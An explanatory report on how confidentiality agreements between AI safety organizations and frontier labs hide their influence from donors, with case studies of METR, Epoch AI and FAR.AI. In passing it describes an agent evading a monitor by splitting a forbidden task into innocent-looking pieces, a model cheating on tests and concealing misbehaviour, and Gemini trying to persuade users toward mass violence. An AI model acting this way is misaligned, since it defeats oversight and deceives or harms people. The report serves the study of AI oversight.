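# Confidentiality agreements and the hidden influence of AI safety organizations on frontier labs

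## What is kept secret, and why does it matter to donors?

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, develop the most capable AI models. Safety organizations are outside groups that work to reduce the risks from AI through testing, research, advice or advocacy. The labs let some of these groups see unreleased models and internal documents, usually on condition that they keep much of what they learn confidential. A safety organization may therefore find a serious fault in a model, or persuade a lab to adopt a stricter policy, and have no right to tell anyone. Several of the best-known safety organizations are nonprofits that depend on donations, so their donors can be paying for results they cannot see.

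### Labs, safety organizations and their dealings

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts a general-purpose AI system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, so a company can drop out of the group if it stops improving its systems. The paper counts only companies that train such systems or significantly extend them as frontier developers, which excludes the many firms that build products on another company's model.

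METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, is among the safety organizations that are most open about how they work. It studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves) are on track to lose control of them. Foundations and individuals pay for most of its work. METR has taken no money from AI companies and turns away gifts from employees of frontier labs, but it uses large amounts of free access to the labs' models.

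Safety organizations work with labs in several ways. In a pre-release test, the lab gives the organization an early version of a model to probe for dangerous abilities. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists such tests going back to GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. In a review, the organization checks the lab's own reasoning about risk. In March 2026, METR published its review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6. Organizations also advise labs on safety policy, which is a looser arrangement. METR developed a scheme in which developers strengthen their safeguards as their models reach measured levels of capability, and many developers have since adopted policies based on the idea. Private briefings are the hardest to see from outside. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had four private predecessors, one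 each for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Under the newest arrangement, outsiders will work inside OpenAI. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) lists four organizations whose staff will serve as "embedded assessors": Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Goodfire, which analyzes the internal workings of models; METR; and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher who finds the access far narrower than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

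Three terms name the restrictions on this kind of work, and a fourth names the thing that donors hope to buy.

- A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which a party promises not to reveal specified information. Outside assessors sign one before they receive non-public material from OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).
- Publication approval is a lab's contractual right to review a text and to refuse or change it before it appears. The contract excerpts that OpenAI printed in the same post require assessors to get its written approval before they publish research from the work.
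- An embargo is a ban on publishing that ends at a set date or event. In September 2026 OpenAI published principles for assessors that include time to fix a finding before it appears, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported.
- Counterfactual influence is the difference between what a lab did and what it would have done without the organization. If a lab delays a release after an outside test, but its own engineers had already settled on the same delay, the counterfactual influence is zero.

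These arrangements have no standard contract. Brundage and colleagues note that labs typically grant access through one-off agreements whose terms the public seldom sees, and a lab can have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work.

### Four things that can be secret

When a safety organization says its work with a lab is confidential, it may be hiding the technical content of the work, the existence of the relationship, the change the lab made, or the money and access exchanged. METR's internal confidentiality policy makes similar distinctions. As METR described it in February 2026, the policy covers nonpublic access, lab relationships, policy work and funding, and sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed.

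An agreement can keep some findings secret even when the project's subject and funding are public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the project lasts six weeks and examines whether OpenAI's internal tests catch behavior such as deception and manipulation. It also says that Transluce receives no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. But the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information.

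METR's rules for unreleased models go much further. Its staff refer to such a model by a random animal name, such as "playful-panda", and to its developer as the "playful-panda lab", even when both people in the conversation know which company they mean. METR also warns staff against confirming that it *lacks* access to something, because a listener could work out by elimination what it does have access to.

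An invented example is the easiest way to see how each kind of secrecy harms a donor. Tern is a small nonprofit with a $2 million annual budget. It tests a lab's new agent before release and finds that the lab's monitoring software misses an agent that splits a forbidden task into small, innocent-looking pieces. The lab rebuilds the monitor and releases the agent three weeks late.

Suppose the lab keeps only the technical details secret. It announces that Tern found a way past the monitor, and that the lab rebuilt the monitor and delayed the release as a result. Tern's donors lose little, though they are less able to judge how serious the flaw was. They may well prefer this secrecy, since a working method for evading a monitor is a bad thing to publish.

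Now suppose that the relationship is secret. The lab announces a better monitor and a short delay without crediting anyone. In its annual report, Tern mentions "confidential work with leading developers", but an organization whose emails to the labs went unanswered could print the same phrase. A donor cannot ask the lab for a reference, because neither side may confirm that they worked together.

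Keeping the change secret does similar damage in a different way. Everybody knows that Tern tested the agent, but the lab never mentions the new monitor or explains the delay. The donor therefore sees exactly what they would have seen if the lab had ignored Tern's report.

Hidden money causes a different problem. If the lab had quietly given Tern $500,000 worth of free model use, donors would still have the evidence of influence, but they would probably trust it too much, since an organization that needs a lab's credits has a reason to describe the lab favorably. They would also miss a clue about whether the work needed their money. OpenAI does offer payment or credits to all of its outside assessors, never conditional on the result, and some decline.

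### From activity to reduced risk

Tern's donors want its tests to lower the chance of disaster. To believe that their money has done this, they have to accept four links between their donations and that lower chance.

| Link | What the donor must establish | In Tern's case | What cuts the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | The organization did the work | Tern tested the agent | A secret relationship |
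| Influence on a decision | The lab acted because of it | The lab rebuilt the monitor in response to Tern's finding | A secret relationship or a secret change |
| Counterfactual difference | The lab would not have done the same anyway | The lab's own staff would have missed the flaw, or found it too late | Internal records that only the lab holds |
| Reduced risk | The change made harm less likely | The new monitor catches agents that the old one missed | Secret technical content |

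An organization's work with a lab proves little about its influence on that lab. METR has made this point about its own early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, which it ran under NDA and with no formal expectation that they would inform the labs' deployment decisions. But outside testing does sometimes change what a lab releases. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the British and American government AI institutes that found safety issues, which the developers then addressed before release.

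An unusually complete public example comes from OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI had estimated how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for biological or cyber attacks, and it asked outside assessors to criticize the method. Their comments led to changes in the final process. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others. A donor to one of those assessors can therefore trace the assessor's advice to a change at the lab without seeing anything confidential.

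Most influence is hard to document, because the best evidence that a report changed a decision is often someone at the lab saying so, and such remarks are hard to publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI, under which Apollo may not publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can still disclose that it declined.

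Even when nothing is secret, it is hard to tell whether an outcome would have been different without a particular organization's work. In a 2011 article on political advocacy in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt compared two American campaigns that used broadly similar methods over many years. The campaign for health care reform produced a law in 2010, while the campaign to limit carbon emissions produced a bill that never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might have been mainly luck. They also wrote that no successful campaign is the work of a single organization, however many groups claim to have been decisive. They advised funders to judge advocates' long-term ability and influence instead of trying to evaluate particular acts of advocacy.

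The records of a lab's decision belong to the lab, which makes the decision hard to trace even though it involves fewer people and less time than an act of Congress. Tern itself may not know whether the lab's engineers were a week away from finding the same flaw. Tern is also probably not the only outside group involved. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments in areas including deception, laboratory biology and offensive hacking. If two organizations privately report the same weakness and the lab fixes it, each can truthfully tell its donors that the lab acted after its report. Neither set of donors can see the overlap, so between them they may count the same fix twice. Teles and Schmitt's advice helps only partly here, because a donor would judge an organization's ability by its record, and part of that record is secret.

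Keeping technical details secret does real harm to a donor's judgment only at the last link, whether the change made the lab safer. A lab can make a change because of Tern and still be no safer if the new monitor fails against the next trick. This gap is easier to fill than the others because a trusted expert could look at the details under an NDA and report only whether the fix was good.

### Legal duty and chosen discretion

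AI safety organizations stay silent partly because of contracts and partly out of discretion. An organization bound by an NDA generally needs the lab's consent to speak until its legal duty of confidentiality expires, and it risks a lawsuit and the loss of its access if it breaks that duty. Discretion is voluntary, so the organization can end it at any time.

Protecting material that labs share in confidence and holding back one's own opinions look alike from outside, and a single organization usually does both. METR, for example, protects labs' confidential material, but it also tells its staff to rely only on public information when they comment on labs. Outside official communications, they are to avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no lab is close to some capability. New employees practice following these rules in conversation by answering mock questions. The companies had no right to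 approve METR's early-2026 risk report, but METR disclosed that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It also acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with the companies had affected its judgment calls.

A donor can usefully ask whether an organization is silent by choice or under a legal duty, because an organization that chose silence can tell the donor more if it wants to, while one under a legal duty first needs the lab's permission. An organization with little to show has an obvious reason to be vague about which applies. Some contracts can also stop an organization from proving that it has to stay silent. The excerpts that OpenAI published, for example, class the terms of the agreement as confidential information. Some newer agreements avoid this problem. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards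 Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the deal.

Legal duties also bind the lab's own staff, who could best confirm a claim of influence. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. The three dispute the company's account, according to a later Associated Press report. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, who points out that California's whistleblower law protects disclosures to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but not disclosures to private third parties. Donors are private third parties, so an employee who tells one without permission that Tern's report changed the release date may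 be risking their job.

Often the only evidence donors have of an organization's influence on a lab is a confidential claim, in which the organization says it influenced the lab but is not allowed to say how. Donors need to know how much weight to give such a claim. They also need to know who benefits from the secrecy. It may protect the public from dangerous details, spare a lab embarrassment, or favor organizations whose staff know donors well enough to be taken at their word.

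## What do the agreements stop safety organizations from saying?

METR has published more about its terms than most safety organizations, so its documents are the best source on what a lab can keep from being published. On some projects OpenAI could have blocked METR's conclusions, while on others the labs could only remove facts.

### Reports that needed OpenAI's approval

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before the model's release in August 2025. It worked under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this in a note on its independence. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, later listed the redactions in a reply on the discussion forum LessWrong:

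- details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI had filled in
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning traces, the text it writes while working through a problem
- some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI on August 1

Sato said that none of this changed the report's conclusions or tone, and thought the review was reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

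The checklist probably matters most to an outside reader. METR used it to ask OpenAI about things that tests alone could not settle. METR told donors in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers had made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. But donors cannot read the answers in full to judge whether that added confidence was justified.

METR published its report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025 under the same condition. This time METR included summaries of OpenAI's assurances, including one that OpenAI had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR assumed the assurances were true without verifying them.

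METR has supported one of its conclusions with confidential information from OpenAI that readers cannot see. It wanted an upper limit on what OpenAI's models might be able to do six months later, measured by "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. It projected past growth forward and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using equally capable models internally for 60 days before release. METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI told it anything on the subject. OpenAI then shared confidential information, and METR wrote that this let it judge the matter with more confidence and that its final limit of 20 hours was justified. Readers cannot tell how long the gap between internal use and release really was.

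METR described OpenAI's approval right in a footnote. The informal understanding was that OpenAI would check for confidential material and intellectual property, not approve conclusions about risk. METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. OpenAI describes its review slightly more broadly, as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking accuracy can catch mistakes, but it also gives a lab a chance to dispute claims it dislikes.

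Some evidence suggests that OpenAI kept to the informal understanding. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, again under an NDA and with OpenAI's approval. METR reported that the model cheated on tests at a higher rate than any public model it had evaluated with the same software. It also reported that the model had concealed misbehavior, a finding based partly on incidents that OpenAI had shared. A company using its approval right to protect its image would probably have objected to those statements.

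METR's statement that it changed nothing important is good evidence about the reports it published, but not about unpublished ones. If a lab used an approval right to block a report, the same agreement could prevent the safety organization from telling anyone.

### How far the duty of confidentiality reaches

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 define confidential information very broadly. The definition includes whatever an assessor learns about OpenAI's products, technology, finances and research, as well as the assessor's own work product. In the invented case of Tern, the nonprofit that found a way past a lab's monitor, a contract like this would make Tern's test results the lab's confidential information, even though Tern designed and ran the test.

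Another clause covers the outputs of "non-public models", which are models that OpenAI has not released by the date the assessor proposes to publish. It also covers unreleased versions of a model, even after another version comes out. If an assessor finds a dangerous fault in an early version, and the lab trains the fault away and releases only the repaired version, the faulty version's outputs stay confidential. Those outputs are needed for the before-and-after comparison that would show what the assessor achieved.

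The confidentiality duty does not apply to information that is already public, that the assessor already had, or that the assessor properly got from someone else. In one excerpt, the duty ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. The same excerpt also allows disclosures that a law or court order requires, although the assessor must try to limit them and let the other side take part in the proceedings.

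A two-year limit would help donors a lot, because they could later ask for the details behind old confidential claims. But OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative and does not say which assessors signed which clauses. The excerpt with the time limit also uses different terms for the parties than the others do, so it may come from a different kind of agreement. The excerpts therefore don't establish that any particular organization will be free to talk after two years.

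### Rules that METR sets for its own staff

An organization that signs a confidentiality agreement must also make sure its employees keep the lab's secrets. At the most restricted level of METR's confidentiality policy, only the researchers directly involved in a test know which lab made an unreleased model, what it can do and when METR is testing it. Only they can generate or read the model's outputs, or open the secret copy of the testing code that METR makes for each evaluation.

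METR prefixes documents and chat channels with their level of secrecy so that staff don't have to remember it. It also warns staff about less obvious leaks, such as a meeting title on the screen outside a conference room or a bet on a public prediction market that could reveal what an employee knows. METR logs slips and near misses and reviews each one.

These internal barriers limit what a donor can learn through friends. A donor might ask a friend at METR, off the record, whether a recent test changed a lab's plans, but a friend who didn't work on that test may not know. An employee's general confidence in METR is some evidence, but it doesn't show whether a test changed a particular lab's decision.

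METR warns against denying that it has access to a lab. If a reporter asks about four labs and METR has access to only one, the employee therefore has to decline all four questions, including the three with harmless answers. An organization with deep access should give the same answer as one with none, which is unfortunate for donors because they can't use those answers to tell the two apart.

METR staff may use only public information when they comment on labs, but this still allows criticism. They may point out that a named lab's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, or that one lab's model did better than another's in METR's tests. An employee who learned privately that a lab had publicly overstated its safeguards could not say so without public evidence.

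Much of METR's work is open despite these rules. Its methods and test tasks circulate more freely inside the organization, and it eventually publishes many of them. METR also says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR's donors can therefore often learn that it works with a lab, but not what the two are currently doing together.

### A report that the labs could not veto

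METR negotiated different terms for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, it wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy and not for approval, and METR made small corrections and additions in response.

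METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements that required approval. It was also unusually frank about what the labs could still do.

The most important concession was that companies could leave the assessment without the public being told. Any of them could have withdrawn, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. Suppose six labs join a similar assessment, and the two with the weakest safeguards drop out after reading their private reports. The public report covers the other four. Even if every sentence in it is true, readers will think better of the industry than they should, because they do not know that anybody left. Nothing suggests that this happened in METR's pilot, but under its terms readers could not have found out if it had.

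The companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public fact about themselves. METR noted a removal only when it thought the removal was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgment. Near the top of the report, it printed a redaction statement, a reviewer's public note on whether the removed material mattered to the conclusions. There METR said that nothing important to the conclusions was missing, except where the report noted otherwise. It explained separately that the companies had removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims. A reviewer can therefore issue such a statement even when a fair amount of evidence is missing.

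METR offered the silent exit and objected to relatively few redactions partly to protect its working relationships with the companies. It also tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. That omission doesn't depend on a contract clause, and it may hurt donors more than the redactions do, because a donor deciding where outside pressure would do the most good would want to know which lab was doing worst.

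METR told donors less about these conditions than it told readers of the full report. Its *Progress Report March - June 2026* (2026) said the project had used unprecedented access and was the most rigorous independent assessment of its kind so far, but did not mention the silent exit or the redactions. METR linked to the full report, so it was not hiding these conditions, but donors who read only the update would have learned about the access and not what METR had conceded to get it.

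### When a lab removes most of the best evidence

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that in private negotiations both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators placed inside one lab from working at another at the same time.

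Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The first public test of the new promises came three weeks later with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

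Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and tell readers whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR could also freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

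Whether Amodei kept his promise depends on what counts as a "finding". Anthropic left METR's main conclusions alone, which is what matters most to readers who already trust METR. Readers who want to check METR's reasoning are much worse off, because they can't see the redacted evidence. METR says that evidence was open to several interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different view.

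METR's terms did not loosen steadily over these 15 months.

| Project | What the lab could do to the text | What METR told readers about removals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI had to approve it | A staff member later listed three redactions, none affecting the conclusions |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | OpenAI had to approve it and could block conclusions based on non-public information | The review changed no conclusions |
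| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Each company could remove its own non-public facts, or withdraw silently | Nothing important was missing, except where noted |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Same as for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | The review changed no conclusions |
| AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could remove any non-public facts | Most of the most informative evidence was missing |

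OpenAI regained its approval right in June 2026, about five weeks after METR had published a report that no company could veto. A donor therefore has to check the terms of each project, because an organization that won good terms once may not get them again. The November assessment also gave readers less of the important evidence than the earlier reports did, even though METR had a clear right to say that evidence was missing. This was probably because METR was looking at more sensitive material. One of Reuters' sources pointed out that the facts a lab most wants to protect can be the ones an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

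### Advice that leaves no report behind

A test usually produces a document, and even if it is heavily redacted, donors can learn from it that the test took place, which model it covered and roughly what it found. Advice on a lab's safety policy is often given in a phone call or as comments on a draft, so donors have to rely on what the organization chooses to put in its own reports.

In its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR describes this work in one sentence, saying it "has continued to support AI companies" in developing their safety policies. It also lists advice on these policies among the high-priority projects it hopes to pursue in 2026, and asks for funding for all of its efforts. METR is much more specific about testing, naming the models it evaluated and the Anthropic risk report it reviewed, and linking to its review of OpenAI's methods for gpt-oss. Its next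 available update, for March to June 2026, does not mention advice on safety policies. The work may have stopped, or it may have continued without being reported.

GovAI, a research organization based in London, says slightly more. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes providing expertise to frontier AI companies on the design and implementation of their safety frameworks as one focus of the year. GovAI's researchers offered independent research and gave feedback on the frameworks. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, says GovAI received a growing number of requests for expert input from institutions including AI companies. Requests from companies are a modest sign that the advice is useful, since they presumably would not keep asking otherwise. But GovAI does not say how many requests it received or how many came from companies.

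A donor who read both organizations' accounts closely would still not know:

- **Which companies they advised.** METR refers to "AI companies" and GovAI to "frontier AI companies". Helping the lab with the weakest policy might matter far more than helping the lab with the strongest.
- **What they recommended.** Feedback on a framework could mean proposing a stricter limit on dangerous capabilities, or fixing an ambiguous definition.
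- **When the advice arrived.** Comments on an early outline can change a policy's structure, while comments on a finished draft rarely do.
- **What the companies adopted, and what they rejected.** Neither organization names a single change that a company made as a result.
- **How much the work cost.** GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, about 60% of it on staff, but its breakdown by type of cost does not show how much went on advising companies.

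GovAI discloses far more about its work with governments than about its work with companies. It names a staff member, Markus Anderljung, as a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it identifies the part of the European Commission through which other staff gave expert opinions. It also gives more detail about its closed meetings. In September 2025 it co-hosted a private discussion of Britain's place in AI under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. GovAI reports the date, the co-host, the topics and the approximate number of guests. If it published a similar entry for its corporate work, with the number of companies and the subject of the advice, donors would learn a good deal and no one would be identified.

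Contracts may forbid such an entry, but GovAI does not say whether they do. It could equally be silent out of courtesy to the companies, or because it thinks donors would not be interested. METR's silence is a little easier to interpret because its confidentiality policy explicitly covers policy work, but it is still unclear whether a lab insisted on secrecy or METR chose it.

Published research gives donors one way around the problem. For example, GovAI researchers have identified concerns with policies that let a company weaken its safeguards when a competitor releases a risky model. Labs publish their safety policies, so anyone can check whether a lab later dropped such a provision. A change in the recommended direction would be weak evidence of influence, since the lab might have had its own reasons or listened to somebody else. But donors could see both the advice and the result, which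 they can't do with GovAI's or METR's accounts of their private advice.

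## What has come to light about work that was once secret?

Some private dealings with labs have become public, in enough detail to compare what an outsider would have believed at the time with what was happening. Epoch AI depended on a lab in a way that few people knew about. METR had a real but limited effect on how OpenAI tested a model. FAR.AI reported a large effect on Google's Gemini, but the effect was hard to confirm and did not last.

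### Epoch AI's undisclosed sponsor

Epoch AI is a research group that measures what AI models can do. In November 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped write. Earlier models solved no more than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI's link to the benchmark emerged the same day, when Epoch added a footnote to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark".

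Until that day, an outsider would have taken FrontierMath for a test that no lab had paid for or seen. Even the footnote revealed little, since "support" could have meant a small donation or free computing. The rest came out in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong that the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, including rival labs.

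The mathematicians had signed NDAs too, but only to keep the problems secret. According to the contractor's post, most of them believed that their work would stay private and that only Epoch would use it. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that a lab was paying, without naming the lab.

Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that Besiroglu apologized and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. According to Epoch's fuller account, it needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, asked before the November launch, and got permission only in time for o3's announcement. But the contract never stopped Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work. Epoch was therefore responsible for some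 of the silence, which a donor who heard only that a contract forbade disclosure could not have known.

The disclosures did not show that o3's score was wrong. OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing o3 on problems whose solutions OpenAI had not seen. Gary Marcus, a well-known skeptic of the industry's claims, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". That goes further than the evidence, but readers did lose their main reason for trusting the score, which was their belief that OpenAI had never seen the problems. They now had to rely on OpenAI's word that it had not trained on them.

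In this case, secrecy hid Epoch's dependence on OpenAI's funding. Epoch says it approached several potential funders before it partnered with OpenAI. A donor who knew that a lab was paying for FrontierMath might have given to something else, or asked whether Epoch could comfortably publish bad news about its client. Epoch has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. The promise was immediately relevant because OpenAI had already commissioned a further set of even harder problems. Donors may still not learn how much money is involved, because the promise doesn't commit Epoch to publishing the sums, and Epoch's clarification doesn't include the amount OpenAI paid.

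### METR's 17 recommendations on gpt-oss

METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang were the outside reviewers who criticized OpenAI's method for estimating the dangers of gpt-oss, which involved training a hostile version of the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with the model in August, reported that the reviewers had together made 22 recommendations and that OpenAI had acted on 11, but didn't break these figures down by reviewer. An outsider could see that criticism had changed the test, but a METR donor couldn't tell how many, if any, of the adopted recommendations came from METR.

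METR (2025) published its own share in October. It had made 17 recommendations, six of which it considered highly urgent.

| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to draw out the model's full abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

METR reports that OpenAI counted nine. The extra one is probably METR's request for clear criteria for rating a model's abilities "High", the danger level OpenAI was testing for. OpenAI listed its criteria among the things it had clarified, but METR considered that request only partly addressed.

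Several of the changes concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model has to fix errors in laboratory procedures. METR paid special attention to this test, the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's earlier model o3 had not beaten human experts. A new model's result on it could therefore decide whether the model counted as High. METR asked OpenAI to train the hostile version on material closer to the test, and OpenAI added laboratory protocols with deliberate errors inserted by o3. OpenAI also reran all the models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA, because an earlier version had overestimated their performance.

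OpenAI turned down the other 11 of the 22 recommendations, and the model card gives its reasons for three that reviewers had marked as highly urgent:

- **Let the model make several attempts and keep the best, in every test.** OpenAI had already done some of this and expected little benefit from rerunning everything.
- **Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria, since it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly.** OpenAI replied that the test gave a safety signal that it would otherwise lack, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.
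- **Measure how much an open model could add by answering questions that closed models refuse.** In OpenAI's past tests, closed models had rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks, so it thought the comparison would reveal little about real malicious ones.

These three probably came from SecureBio or Kang, because METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of METR's urgent requests. OpenAI told METR why it declined the rest of METR's suggestions, but did not include its reasons in the card.

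The published counts are also slightly inconsistent. OpenAI wrote that reviewers had marked 12 recommendations as highly urgent. METR marked six, and if the other reviewers made only the remaining five recommendations, the total cannot exceed 11. OpenAI may have merged overlapping suggestions. A donor comparing organizations by their adoption rates would need to know how each lab counted recommendations.

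An adoption rate can also exaggerate influence. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, which excluded the most demanding ones. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. After the changes, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the hostile version stayed below the High level, and the company went ahead with the release. METR's improvement to a test gave outsiders better grounds for believing the result, but neither organization claims that it changed the decision.

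As with the GPT-5 report, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish all this, and OpenAI approved some pointed criticism. METR reported that when it asked for the High criteria, OpenAI first described a holistic judgment, then said it had set internal thresholds in advance, which it did not share.

But OpenAI did require one material edit. METR had compared the published research paper with an earlier draft to show how OpenAI had responded to the request about criteria. Because OpenAI treats the content of drafts as confidential, it asked METR to remove this comparison, which would have helped donors more than any other passage.

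### FAR.AI and Google's Gemini

FAR.AI is a nonprofit that researches AI safety and tests models for dangerous behavior. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI, which had found that Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence. According to Founders Pledge, after FAR.AI told Google, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on such topics by over 50 percentage points. Without FAR.AI's disclosure, an outsider would have credited the improvement to Google's own staff.

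FAR.AI's test has one AI model try to talk a simulated user into a belief or an action, while another model judges whether each message was an attempt at persuasion. It counts attempts whether or not they would work. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) used 600 topics, 100 of them plainly indefensible, such as mass murder and torture, and tested three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The May 6, 2025 version attempted persuasion very often on the indefensible topics, and FAR.AI reported this to Google. The June 17 version attempted it much less often. On physical violence and the sexual assault of minors, two of the five kinds of indefensible topic, the rate fell by about 50 percentage points.

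The claim grew as people repeated it. The paper offered those two categories as examples and credited the research "in part". That August, the blog post *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reported a fall of more than 50 points on extreme topics in general. In its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI told supporters that this disclosure and its testing of GPT-5 had led Google and OpenAI to make fixes, and asked for up to $4 million a year in extra funding for areas that included persuasion risks. Founders Pledge then added Google's new tests to the account. It also wrote that Gemini had refused the same requests when asked directly, though the paper gives figures for that comparison only for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

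Google did build manipulation tests, but its own account doesn't suggest that FAR.AI prompted them. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes nine studies with over 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India, on subjects such as investments and dietary supplements, and does not mention FAR.AI. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), the research paper on Google's method, builds on a classification of manipulation published in 2024, the year before FAR.AI's disclosure. King notes that the research excludes topics like terrorism and child safety, which Google tests separately. FAR.AI may have influenced those separate tests, which are much closer to what it reported, but King gives no details of them.

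The fall in Gemini's compliance is better evidence. FAR.AI says that Google quickly started work on the problem, so the warning probably had some effect. But only six weeks separated the May and June versions, and the paper doesn't say when in that period FAR.AI contacted Google.

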